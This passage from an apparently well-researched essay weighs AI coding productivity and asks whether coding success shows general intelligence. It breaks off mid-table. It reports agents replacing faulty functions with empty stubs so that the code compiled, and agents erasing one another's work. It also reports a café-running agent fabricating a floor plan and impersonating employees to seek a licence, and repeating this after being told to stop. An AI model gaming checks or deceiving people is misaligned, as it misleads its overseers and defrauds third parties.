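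At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught real bugs, including one where the new program would have freed the same memory twice.

Bun's tests contributed at least as much to the rewrite as its code did. They were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, and checked Bun's behaviour from outside, so the same tests worked on both the old program and the new one. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first draft took about two days, but none of it compiled, and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went into getting the program to run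 and pass its tests on six combinations of operating system and processor.

Supervision mattered too. In the first minutes of the full run, several agents used commands that hid or erased one another's work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. When he later asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He also checked that the tests were really running before he merged the new version.

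Sumner later counted 19 faults that the port had introduced, all of which his team fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a check in the Zig code also added a file to a list that the feature needed. The equivalent check in Rust runs in test builds, but the compiler removes it from the finished version, so the file wasn't added and the feature broke for users despite working in tests.

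The port has held up well in use. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026), a software developer, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy on his computer. The cloud company Prisma tested the port on two problems it had with the old version. A memory leak that had pushed the old version's memory use past 900 megabytes did not recur, and database connections that used to freeze after a pause now recovered. The release notes for Bun 1.4 list the move to Rust.

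Few programming jobs start with a complete working version of the program and more than a million checks. A company that wants a new product has neither, so its agents would have to make many design decisions that had already been made in Bun's old code. The port is strong evidence that agents can do an enormous amount of well-specified work, but much weaker evidence that they could have designed Bun.

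The Bun port also shows why the time AI saves can differ from the value it adds. Doing three engineer-years of work in 11 days cuts the time by a factor of about 100, not counting the work after the merge. But Sumner writes that without AI he would never have attempted the port and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. The computing, which would have cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, therefore made Bun more stable but didn't replace three years of engineering that the company had planned to pay for. Measured by volume, though, the port added about a million lines of code.

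### Trials with and without AI

Measuring how much time AI saves in everyday work requires an estimate of how long the same jobs would have taken without it. A randomized trial provides this by choosing at random which jobs can be done with AI. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. On average, the developers believed that AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an estimate that was too favourable by about 40 percentage points.

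That trial used tools from February to June 2025, which are now badly out of date. METR began another in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and by February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks. The original developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

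METR doesn't trust these numbers, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because METR might forbid them to use AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI.

Leaving out a few such jobs can hide most of the effect. Say a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten take 65 hours without AI and 47 with it, a saving of 28%. If he keeps the tenth task out of the trial, AI appears to save nothing.

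METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Some developers ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while they waited, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but it can't tell from the data how much larger.

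From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median self-reported estimate was a threefold increase in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, depending on how the question was worded. People spend some of the time they save on tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive display of her data, which would have taken much longer without AI but adds little to the project.

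Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed, on two or more questions, that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and keen users of AI may have been more likely to answer.

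### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Employees could use commercial AI tools with no spending limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers across 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

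By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The average developer submitted 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. In this real case, a 90% share came with a much bigger gain than in the imaginary programmer's week, but far less than the tenfold productivity that Amodei suggested in October 2025.

Some of the increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, and adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. If a new user goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those coworkers go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.25 (1.5 ÷ 1.2). In the researchers' preferred version of the analysis, AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46.

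The estimate is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random. Other versions of the calculation include the months soon after a developer started as well as the later ones, and give average gains of 14% to 42%. Every version shows a gain, but the smallest gains are not clearly different from zero.

He and his colleagues found little sign that people had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the increase was greatest for new features and bug fixes. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But these checks don't show that customers got twice as much from the company, and a rise in bug fixes could partly reflect faults in the new code.

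The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a review with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same person.

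The company has seen no obvious damage from AI-written code so far. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than to submit a new feature. Those measures would miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, problems that can take years to matter.

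The cost of the tools rose faster than the output. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while the number of pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.7, so AI fees per pull request rose more than tenfold. The monthly spending is still small beside a programmer's salary. At Anthropic, however, the value of the company's own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, has exceeded its spending on staff since April 2026, not counting pay in shares.

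### From more code to more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gain from AI tools further, to the point where a program reaches its users. They used GitHub records and Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. By 2026, many people who appeared not to use AI were using it privately, so the study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier.

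They studied tools that complete code as a person types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take a task and work alone. Combined, these tools had the following effects:

| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

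Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases, the numbered versions of a program that developers publish for others to use, rose by 30%. Activity rose more than releases with each kind of tool. For example, agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. How well extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, it can't make up for any. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. For one stage, with code and human effort given equal weight to keep the example simple, the formula is:

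Y = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Y is the stage's output, A is the amount of code coming in and H is the human effort, each relative to its level before AI. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If A doubles and H stays at 1, Y is 1.21. If A rises tenfold, Y is 1.26, and even an unlimited supply of code would not raise it above 1.26. After the first doubling, further gains in output depend almost entirely on the people at the next stage.

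The number of releases may understate the gain. Based on the table, a release now contains about 1.9 times as many pull requests as before (2.5 ÷ 1.3), so users may get more improvements in each one. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, which accounts for much of the paid work.

Demirer and colleagues, however, found no sign that people are using more software. They counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four. A rising share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether many of these apps are poor or whether good ones are going unnoticed among so many others.

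### Whether reorganization will close the gap

AI speeds up writing code, but other parts of software development still depend on people. Someone has to decide what to build, agree with other teams on how it should fit together, test it in realistic conditions and take responsibility for releasing it. These steps could keep up when code was slow to write, but now they hold up the work.

An optimist would answer that companies have barely begun to reorganize around the tools. One study of a company using AI draws a comparison with the spread of computers in business from the 1970s to the 1990s. Firms spent heavily on computers, but productivity rose only where they also changed how people worked, taught new skills and gave employees more power to make decisions. The gains at the company studied were similarly slow to arrive. Output hardly moved when the target was announced, rose by about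 12% when a developer started using AI, and doubled only after about nine months of use, so a short trial would have measured only the 12% rise.

However, better models arrived during the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of practice. They also found a difference within the company that slow reorganization does not easily explain. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not clearly different from zero. Both groups of projects had the same management and the same budget for tools. Old code is probably harder for agents to work on, partly because of the technology it uses. A port like Bun's might eventually remove that obstacle, but only where the tests are good enough.

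The company's main change to how it works was to let software approve more of its code. This removes the wait for human review, which may be a sensible tradeoff for routine changes. It is riskier for difficult ones if the automatic reviewers are as weak as those in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, where models judged finished work correctly only 53% of the time. Much of the human review may have been unnecessary, or the problems caused by skipping it may not have appeared yet. Stable figures up to April 2026 are consistent with both explanations.

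Reorganization should still raise the gain well above the 30% that Demirer and colleagues found for releases. Many of the developers in their data had used agents for only a short time, and a doubling of pull requests at one well-funded company shows that more is possible. But reorganizing a software company doesn't give its customers more time to use new apps.

Being able to produce code with little effort may help teams most in deciding what to build. A team that once argued over three designs can now have agents build all three, test them with users and keep the best. The team will report three times as much AI-written code for one finished feature, but that feature may well be better.

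## Whether coding success shows general intelligence

A team that has agents build three versions of a feature still has to decide which one to keep. Agents that could make that decision as well as they write the code would be good at more than programming. Many people think the code alone already shows as much, and their argument has three premises:

1. Hard software work needs general abilities, such as planning, abstraction and learning from error.
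2. Models succeed at hard software work by having those abilities.
3. The abilities carry over to other kinds of work.

Coding success shows general intelligence only if programming requires general abilities, models use those abilities to program, and the abilities carry over to other tasks. Chess turned out not to need general abilities, and programming might not either. Even if people need them to program, a model might get the same result in some other way. And a model might plan a software project well without being able to plan a wedding.

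### What hard programming requires

Programs deal with almost everything people do, so programmers keep having to learn about other people's work. *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus's 2025 critique of METR's chart, describes one of the harder tasks behind the chart. The program has to process payments that arrive from different time zones in different currencies, and recognize when two records refer to the same payment. The specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts took 23 hours 37 minutes on average. The programmer has to divide the problem into parts, find rules that cover many special cases, and revise them when a test exposes an exception. A person probably could not do that without planning, abstraction and learning from error.

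*AGI is Here* makes much the same argument. It sets four criteria for general intelligence and says it is hard to deny that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 meet the first three, which are thinking, planning and achieving goals.

But the tasks models have succeeded at leave out much of what makes software work hard. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas people at work are often unsure what needs doing and may disagree about whether the result is good. Witkin also notes in *Against the METR graph* that mistakes on METR's tasks rarely carry a penalty. In the payments task, the model had to plan, but a person had already set the goal and defined in the specification what counts as a duplicate.

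Models may also need to learn less from their mistakes than people do. A coding agent reacts to an error message during a session, but its parameters don't change while it works, so it keeps what it learned only if it saves a note. In late 2025 many people in the industry believed that AI could not do significant jobs without "continual learning", the ability to keep learning from experience. Coding agents then improved dramatically within two months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin says that as far as he could tell there had been no progress on continual learning. He attributes the improvement to more data and computing power, which made mistakes at each step so rare that delegating a well-specified task became faster than doing it.

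If Wiblin is right that models succeeded at coding without learning on the job, their success cannot be evidence that they learn that way. One reader of *AGI is Here* argued that agents that update their own notes already have a weak form of continual learning. That may be enough for many jobs, though a note helps only if the agent has drawn the right lesson.

### Why code is easy to train on

Memory alone can't explain how models program. They fix faults in private code that they are unlikely to have seen, and recent models are much less likely than GPT-4 to repeat an action that has already failed. A system that can trace an unfamiliar fault to its cause is reasoning about the program in any ordinary sense of the word, however it works internally.

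The ability could still be specific to code, because code offers a kind of practice that hardly any other work does. Examples are abundant, and public projects include records of how and why programmers changed the code, as well as the finished programs. Tests can check an attempt automatically within seconds or minutes. Attempts are also easy to repeat, because a computer can restore a project to its starting point.

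Suppose a test run takes one minute and a company trains a model on 32 copies of a project at once. That gives 46,080 scored attempts a day. Now suppose the company wants to train a model to choose a café's menu, and it takes two months to see whether a menu makes money. With 32 cafés, the company gets 32 results in two months, compared with about 2.8 million for the coding task. The cafés also differ in location, staff and local competition, so a good result may have nothing to do with the menu.

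Wiblin calls this difference "feedback density" and says that METR and many others consider it the best single predictor of where AI will advance fastest. AI companies have also worked harder on coding than on any other skill. Programmers are expensive, so tools that do their work have a large market, and the companies also want to automate their own research. *How to game the METR plot* adds that a company can buy more training tasks of any kind from specialist suppliers. A company could buy tasks in law or management too, but it would usually have to pay experts to judge the attempts.

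This weakens the comparison with a human programmer. When a person becomes an excellent programmer after a few years, we infer that she learns quickly and could probably learn another profession. When a model reaches the same standard after millions of attempts, we know it can program, but we have much weaker evidence of how fast it would learn something else. This matters because there are many jobs for which companies can't provide that much practice.

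One reader of *AGI is Here*, who had found earlier models confused outside coding, thought Opus 4.6 planned well enough in enough areas to have something like a complete set of skills. But he thought those areas differed from a person's, and he expected it to do badly in abstract fields where feedback is poor.

### Experiments on transfer

Researchers can test whether abilities carry over by training a model on code or mathematics and measuring what else improves. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), by Aryabumi, Su and colleagues at the company Cohere, compared small models pretrained with and without code. Adding code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so a model that had scored 50% on reasoning would rise to about 54%. Coding performance rose twelvefold, so training on code helped far more with coding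 than with other abilities. The largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to today's much larger models.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a later stage of training in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They tested more than 20 openly available models trained to reason, and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much at other tasks. They also trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Versions that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost some of their other abilities, while those that learned by reinforcement, from scores on their own attempts, also improved on other kinds of task. Developers of coding agents rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so this is the best experimental support for the view that training these agents improves abilities beyond coding.

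The benefits of reinforcement learning seem to depend on what the model has already read. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected 92,000 problems from six fields, each with an answer that a program could check. Training on other fields readily improved performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and tables improved substantially only when the model trained on those fields directly. By this account, reinforcement learning partly teaches a model to make better use of what it already knows. It might therefore help more with medicine or law, which have been written about extensively, than with the unwritten habits of a particular company.

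None of these experiments tested work that lasts for weeks or has no agreed answer. Their results are also hard to apply to the best commercial models, because AI companies train those models on many kinds of work at once. If a new model is better at both programming and accountancy, outsiders can't tell whether training on programming improved its accountancy or the company also bought accountancy tasks to train it on.

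### Progress outside coding

Models have also improved greatly at some things other than code. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that recent gains were particularly large where answers are easy to verify. Mathematics is the clearest case. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. During that time Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, but this can't account for such a large rise.

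Models have also produced new mathematics. Wiblin describes how an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It was an ordinary language model without special training in mathematics, and it used no mathematical software. It listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and tried them until one worked, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Few mathematicians had tried to disprove the conjecture because most believed it.

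ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of generality because it consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a minimal test of how a system copes with novelty and ambiguity, makes plans and adapts. People can solve all the games. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. GPT-6 Astra, which achieved that score, scored 99.9% on the same day in a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing context. Both scores show that a model can work out an unfamiliar situation. But players can still tell when they have completed a level, while in real life it is often unclear whether a task is finished.

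The next table compares these results with three tests that look more like ordinary work. OSWorld (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) tests whether a model can operate desktop programs. OpenAI's GDPval covers office tasks in 44 occupations, and Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 to run a simulated vending machine. Wiblin supplies the figures for the last two.

| Test | Earlier best result | Later best result |
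|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| OSWorld | 12.2% (April 2024) | 72.7% (February 2026) |
| GDPval | graders preferred the AI's work about 40% of the time (September 2025) | graders preferred the professional's work less than 5% of the time (July 2026) |
| Vending-Bench 2 | about $1,000 (mid-2025) | about $10,000 (mid-2026) |

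The later OSWorld result is Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 on a corrected version of the test, and it roughly matches the 72.4% that people scored on the original. Anthropic claims further gains in computer use for Claude Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026). A program can check OSWorld's tasks by inspecting the computer afterwards, for example to see whether the right file exists.

GDPval results are harder to dismiss as a by-product of automatic checking. The tasks, written by people with at least 14 years' experience, ask for documents that a financial adviser or an estate agent might produce, and no simple test can measure the quality of such documents. Human experts judged the original results, but AI graders judged the later ones. Wiblin thinks people might be less favourable to the models. He still considers the improvement real, because less than a year earlier AI graders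 preferred the human work. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 1,846 on a related test, GDPval-AA v2, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1,735. If the scale works like chess ratings, graders would prefer Opus 5.5's work to Fable 5.1's about 65% of the time.

So AI has improved even at work that no program can mark right or wrong, at least when an expert has defined the task clearly. It does much worse when it also has to decide what the task is.

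### Whole jobs and messy work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design and video. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Those agents are now old, and newer ones have probably done better. AA-Briefcase, a more recent benchmark, tests models on a month's work in fields such as product management, where they have to sort through thousands of untidy files and balance the demands of different people. Wiblin reports that Claude Fable 5, the leader in July 2026, completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time, although models did many of the individual parts well.

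Vending-Bench 2's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000, at least six times as much as the best models. The best strategy is rather strange and involves bargaining suppliers down until the stock is almost free and selling only items with very high profit margins. Wiblin says the models fail mainly because they don't stop to think about how to win. Some newer models also earn less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically, so the score partly depends on how ruthless a model is.

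Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put models in charge of real businesses. One agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. It also made up the floor plan for that application, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. After being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It ordered 120 eggs for a café that can't cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food. In two months it sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

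A shop in San Francisco run by another agent, Luna, went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna was fairly good at daily operations but barely considered long-term strategy. Many new businesses run by people also lose money, and there was no similar café with a human manager for comparison, so the losses alone are weak evidence of poor management. Mona's individual mistakes are more informative, because a competent manager wouldn't order eggs without a stove, and most of the mistakes have nothing to do with how competitive the café trade is.

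METR has recently begun to test judgement more directly. In September, it spent ten working days testing Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks related to AI research (METR, 2026). One was a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, whose results can be timed. Another, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, drew on a collection of arguments that people had rated. The tests helped assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. Although Opus 5.5 leads some of the hardest coding benchmarks, Anthropic concluded that it "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", and says external testing was consistent with this.

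The judgement tasks in METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, were again relevant to AI research. In one task described by Newsroom America, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

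The philosophy result is the more useful of the two because it includes a comparison with people. The finding of zero useful designs doesn't show how close the models came to a good one, and it is unclear how many first drafts by human researchers would have passed. Philosophical arguments are an unusual subject, though, because well-informed people disagree about them. Still, the same models solve research-level mathematics, and their weakness appears just where there is no quick way to check an answer. Writing may be another example. In *AI #196*, a November 2026 newsletter that celebrates a run of AI-assisted mathematical proofs, Zvi says that AIs remain "remarkably bad" at it.

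### Whether the gap is closing

Models are also improving at messy work. Wiblin describes the change as "from catastrophic failure to mere failure". In the AI Village, a project that gives groups of models real-world assignments, earlier models forgot what they were doing and needed people to intervene. More recent ones have raised $2,000 for charity and organized a park event that 23 people attended, though they still spend too much time planning instead of acting.

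It is much harder to tell whether models are catching up with their own performance on clean tasks or falling further behind it, and Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI. The two kinds of work have no common unit. On Vending-Bench 2, for example, the final balance rose tenfold in a year, but because the models began with $500, their profit rose nineteenfold, from about $500 to $9,500. As a share of a human result of $60,000, the balance rose from about 2% to 17%. Comparing any of these figures with a rise from 5% to 97.6% in mathematics doesn't show which ability grew faster.

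Human working time is the nearest thing to a common unit for comparing tasks. Kwa and colleagues used it and found that AI improved at similar rates on messier and less messy tasks, but even their messiest tasks were less messy than running a café.

### What it means that scores rise together

Another argument for general ability relies on the pattern of scores across many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one number for each model, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it to an IQ score. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a curve like METR's:

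score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the same as in METR's formula. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once.

Suppose α is 0.2 and two benchmarks, one in coding and one in law, have difficulties of 140 and 150. A model with a capability of 140 would score 50% in coding and 12% in law. A model with a capability of 150 would score 88% in coding and 50% in law. If real scores behave like this, one number predicts a model's performance in both fields.

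AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, including new ones, which would be surprising if companies had only trained them for each test separately. This pattern counts against the idea that coding is an isolated skill, like chess.

A model's scores in coding and other skills can rise together without a common cause inside the model. A child's shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age, though neither causes the other. AI companies have spent more each year on computing power, coding tasks and training for office work, so scores in coding and law would rise together even if neither skill helped the other. A fairer test is to compare models of about the same age and cost, and check whether the ones that code best also do best at other tasks.

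Such comparisons show a common ability and a good deal of specialisation. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI looked for patterns in scores that general capability did not explain. The main one was that some models, most clearly Anthropic's Claude models, were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. Rankings can change even between related tests. According to Business Today, Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 66.4% to 57.9%, but Astra does better on the science version of the test.

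A single number also leaves out how uneven a model's abilities are. If a model scored 88% on the coding benchmark and only 12% on the law one, its best-fitting capability would be 145, which implies scores of 73% and 27%. Someone who saw only the index would expect the model to be worse at coding and better at law than it is.

The most serious limitation is the choice of tests. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because researchers need results they can score mechanically. An index built from such tests can show a common ability across checkable tasks, but not that this ability extends to work the tests leave out. Psychologists take a general factor in human test scores seriously partly because it predicts how people do at school and at work. In the nearest equivalent so far, forecasts based on the AI index greatly overstated the length of real tasks that agents can do reliably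 at OpenAI and Google.

### Two imaginary programmers

An AI could write code perfectly and still be unable to tell which programs are worth writing. For example, a hospital where a fifth of patients miss their appointments might ask it for a reminder app. The app could be faultless and still not improve attendance, if most of those patients had remembered their appointments but had no way to get to the hospital in the morning. Someone who asked a few of them would move the appointments to the afternoon, and might not write any software.

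An AI programmer that could implement any specification but couldn't decide what to build would get full marks on every benchmark that supplies a specification. It would still lack one of the most valuable abilities people have. It would not be generally intelligent by the usual definition, since strategy, management and most research involve deciding what to do. Such a system is logically possible, so skill at writing code can't by itself prove general intelligence.

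One could object that the hospital's programmer wasn't perfect, because finding out what the client needs is part of the job. In this broad sense, "hard software work" does need general abilities, but models have not yet shown that they are good at it. They are very good at the narrower task of building what a specification describes, which needs much less than general intelligence. The argument from coding seems convincing when people use the broad meaning in the first premise and the narrow one in the second.

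The other imaginary programmer is much more capable. It is good only at programming, but it writes a specialist tool for every task it can't do itself. If someone asks it to play chess, it writes a chess program. If a café owner wants to know how much milk to order, it writes a program that predicts sales from past receipts and the weather.

Deep Blue could only play chess, but programming skill can extend to anything a program can do, including learning. Real models already show some of this breadth. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports a test in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs, and Opus 5.5 beat the expert's version on 86 of 100 tasks. A physicist can use a faster simulation whether or not the agent understands physics as she does. If a system could do every kind of work with tools it built itself, it would be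 generally intelligent, because the definition concerns what a system can do, not how it does it.

Writing tools for other tasks stops working when the AI programmer can't tell whether a tool is any good. It can test a chess program by playing games and a sales forecast by comparing it with last month's receipts. A tool for choosing research questions would need examples of good and bad choices, and researchers may not know for years which were good. The programmer could train the tool to imitate experts, but the tool would inherit their mistakes, and the programmer couldn't tell where it had surpassed them. Tools also don't help with tasks that depend on trust between people, such as persuading two feuding coworkers to share a shift.

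An AI also has to notice that it needs a tool. Mona orders items for the café as it thinks of them instead of on a regular schedule. A short program that checked the stock every afternoon and sent an order before the deadline would prevent many of the shortages, and the model behind Mona could presumably write one in minutes. The model is weak at recognizing that several shortages are one recurring problem with a simple fix, and more programming skill would not help with that.

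### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

People who say general intelligence is already here often mean something fairly modest. *AGI is Here* called the models of February 2026 "minimum viable AGI", meaning that they were just general enough to deserve the name. It acknowledged that they lacked full continual learning and a body. It attributed their inability to make a sandwich mainly to the harness, and expected some progress in robotics to fix it. Its fourth criterion requires only that a system can meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can, and Mona arguably meets it as a café manager. If general intelligence means competence across most kinds of cognitive work, the standard is higher, and the results on whole jobs suggest models had not reached it by mid-2026.

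Some of his readers wanted an even stricter test. One argued that a system is narrow if it fails at even one computer task that a typical person can do. Another borrowed Toby Ord's analogy of hikers who climb into a cloud and can't say when they entered it. The analogy fits the evidence better than a single threshold does, because models are far better than most people at mathematics but worse at running a shop.

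Gary Marcus has long denied that results on software tasks show general ability. In 2025 he ridiculed a prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take people over an hour. He thought it failed even a simple test involving the letters in "strawberry". That example is a poor guide to models that now do original mathematics, and GDPval suggests they can do many well-specified tasks that take people over an hour. His doubts about the messiest tasks have held up better. In September 2026 he also disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

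The computer scientist Yann LeCun has a more fundamental objection. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that machines need to learn how the physical world works from data such as video, and to plan by predicting the results of their actions. Better coding scores don't answer this objection, since coding takes place entirely in text. His earlier argument that language models were bound to fail at long tasks, because a small chance of error at each step compounds, has held up poorly. Errors still accumulate, but models have become accurate enough, and good enough at using tests to correct themselves, to complete jobs that take a person days.

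Wiblin is between these camps. He accepts that models are excellent at clean tasks and improving at messy ones, but he doesn't know how long messy work will hold them back. He says he would change his view considerably if Andon Labs' businesses started making a profit competing against human managers. That would be more convincing than another record on a coding benchmark, because a model managing a business has to choose its own tasks and can't practise on a real café thousands of times a day.

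## Faster coding and faster AI research

A model that runs a café badly could still help build its successor, because AI research needs a lot of software and researchers now let agents write most of it. How much this speeds up research depends on how much of researchers' work is coding and on whether more code leads to more discoveries.

### Where a researcher's time goes

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more if it read easy texts before hard ones. She spends 5 hours settling on the question, 10 designing an experiment, and 50 writing code to sort the texts, train two small models and compare them. The computer takes 25 hours to train the models, and she spends another 10 interpreting the results. The project takes 100 hours in total. If an agent makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 5 hours and the project takes 55, so her research goes 1.8 times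 as fast.

This is an example of Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. The general formula is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. With f at 0.5 and s at 10, the speed-up is 1 / 0.55, or 1.82. If coding became a hundred times faster, the speed-up would rise only to 1.98. It could never pass 2, because the other 50 hours would remain even if coding took no time.

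Waiting for the computer took a quarter of the time in the original project and takes 45% in the faster one. A better coding agent can do little to shorten the wait, but help with the other steps would still save time. If AI also halved the time for designing the experiment and interpreting the results, the project would take 45 hours, and research would go 2.2 times as fast as it did originally.

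### When code becomes cheap

Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same project in the same way, but people seldom do that when one part of their work becomes much faster. She could start a second project while the first is training, and she wouldn't lose time waiting as long as there were enough chips for both. Instead of spending a day working out which of six ways to sort the texts is most promising, she could also have an agent program all six and train a small model on each.

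The elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for software releases, measures how well extra code can stand in for other work. In a note of July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR gives a formula for the gain when researchers divide their time in the best possible way:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

U is the researcher's overall gain, β is the share of time that went into coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding has become, and σ is the elasticity. If σ is 0, the formula turns into Amdahl's law. If σ is 1, it becomes U = g^β. For a researcher who used to code half the time and now codes ten times faster, it gives these results:

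| Elasticity (σ) | How well code replaces other work | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
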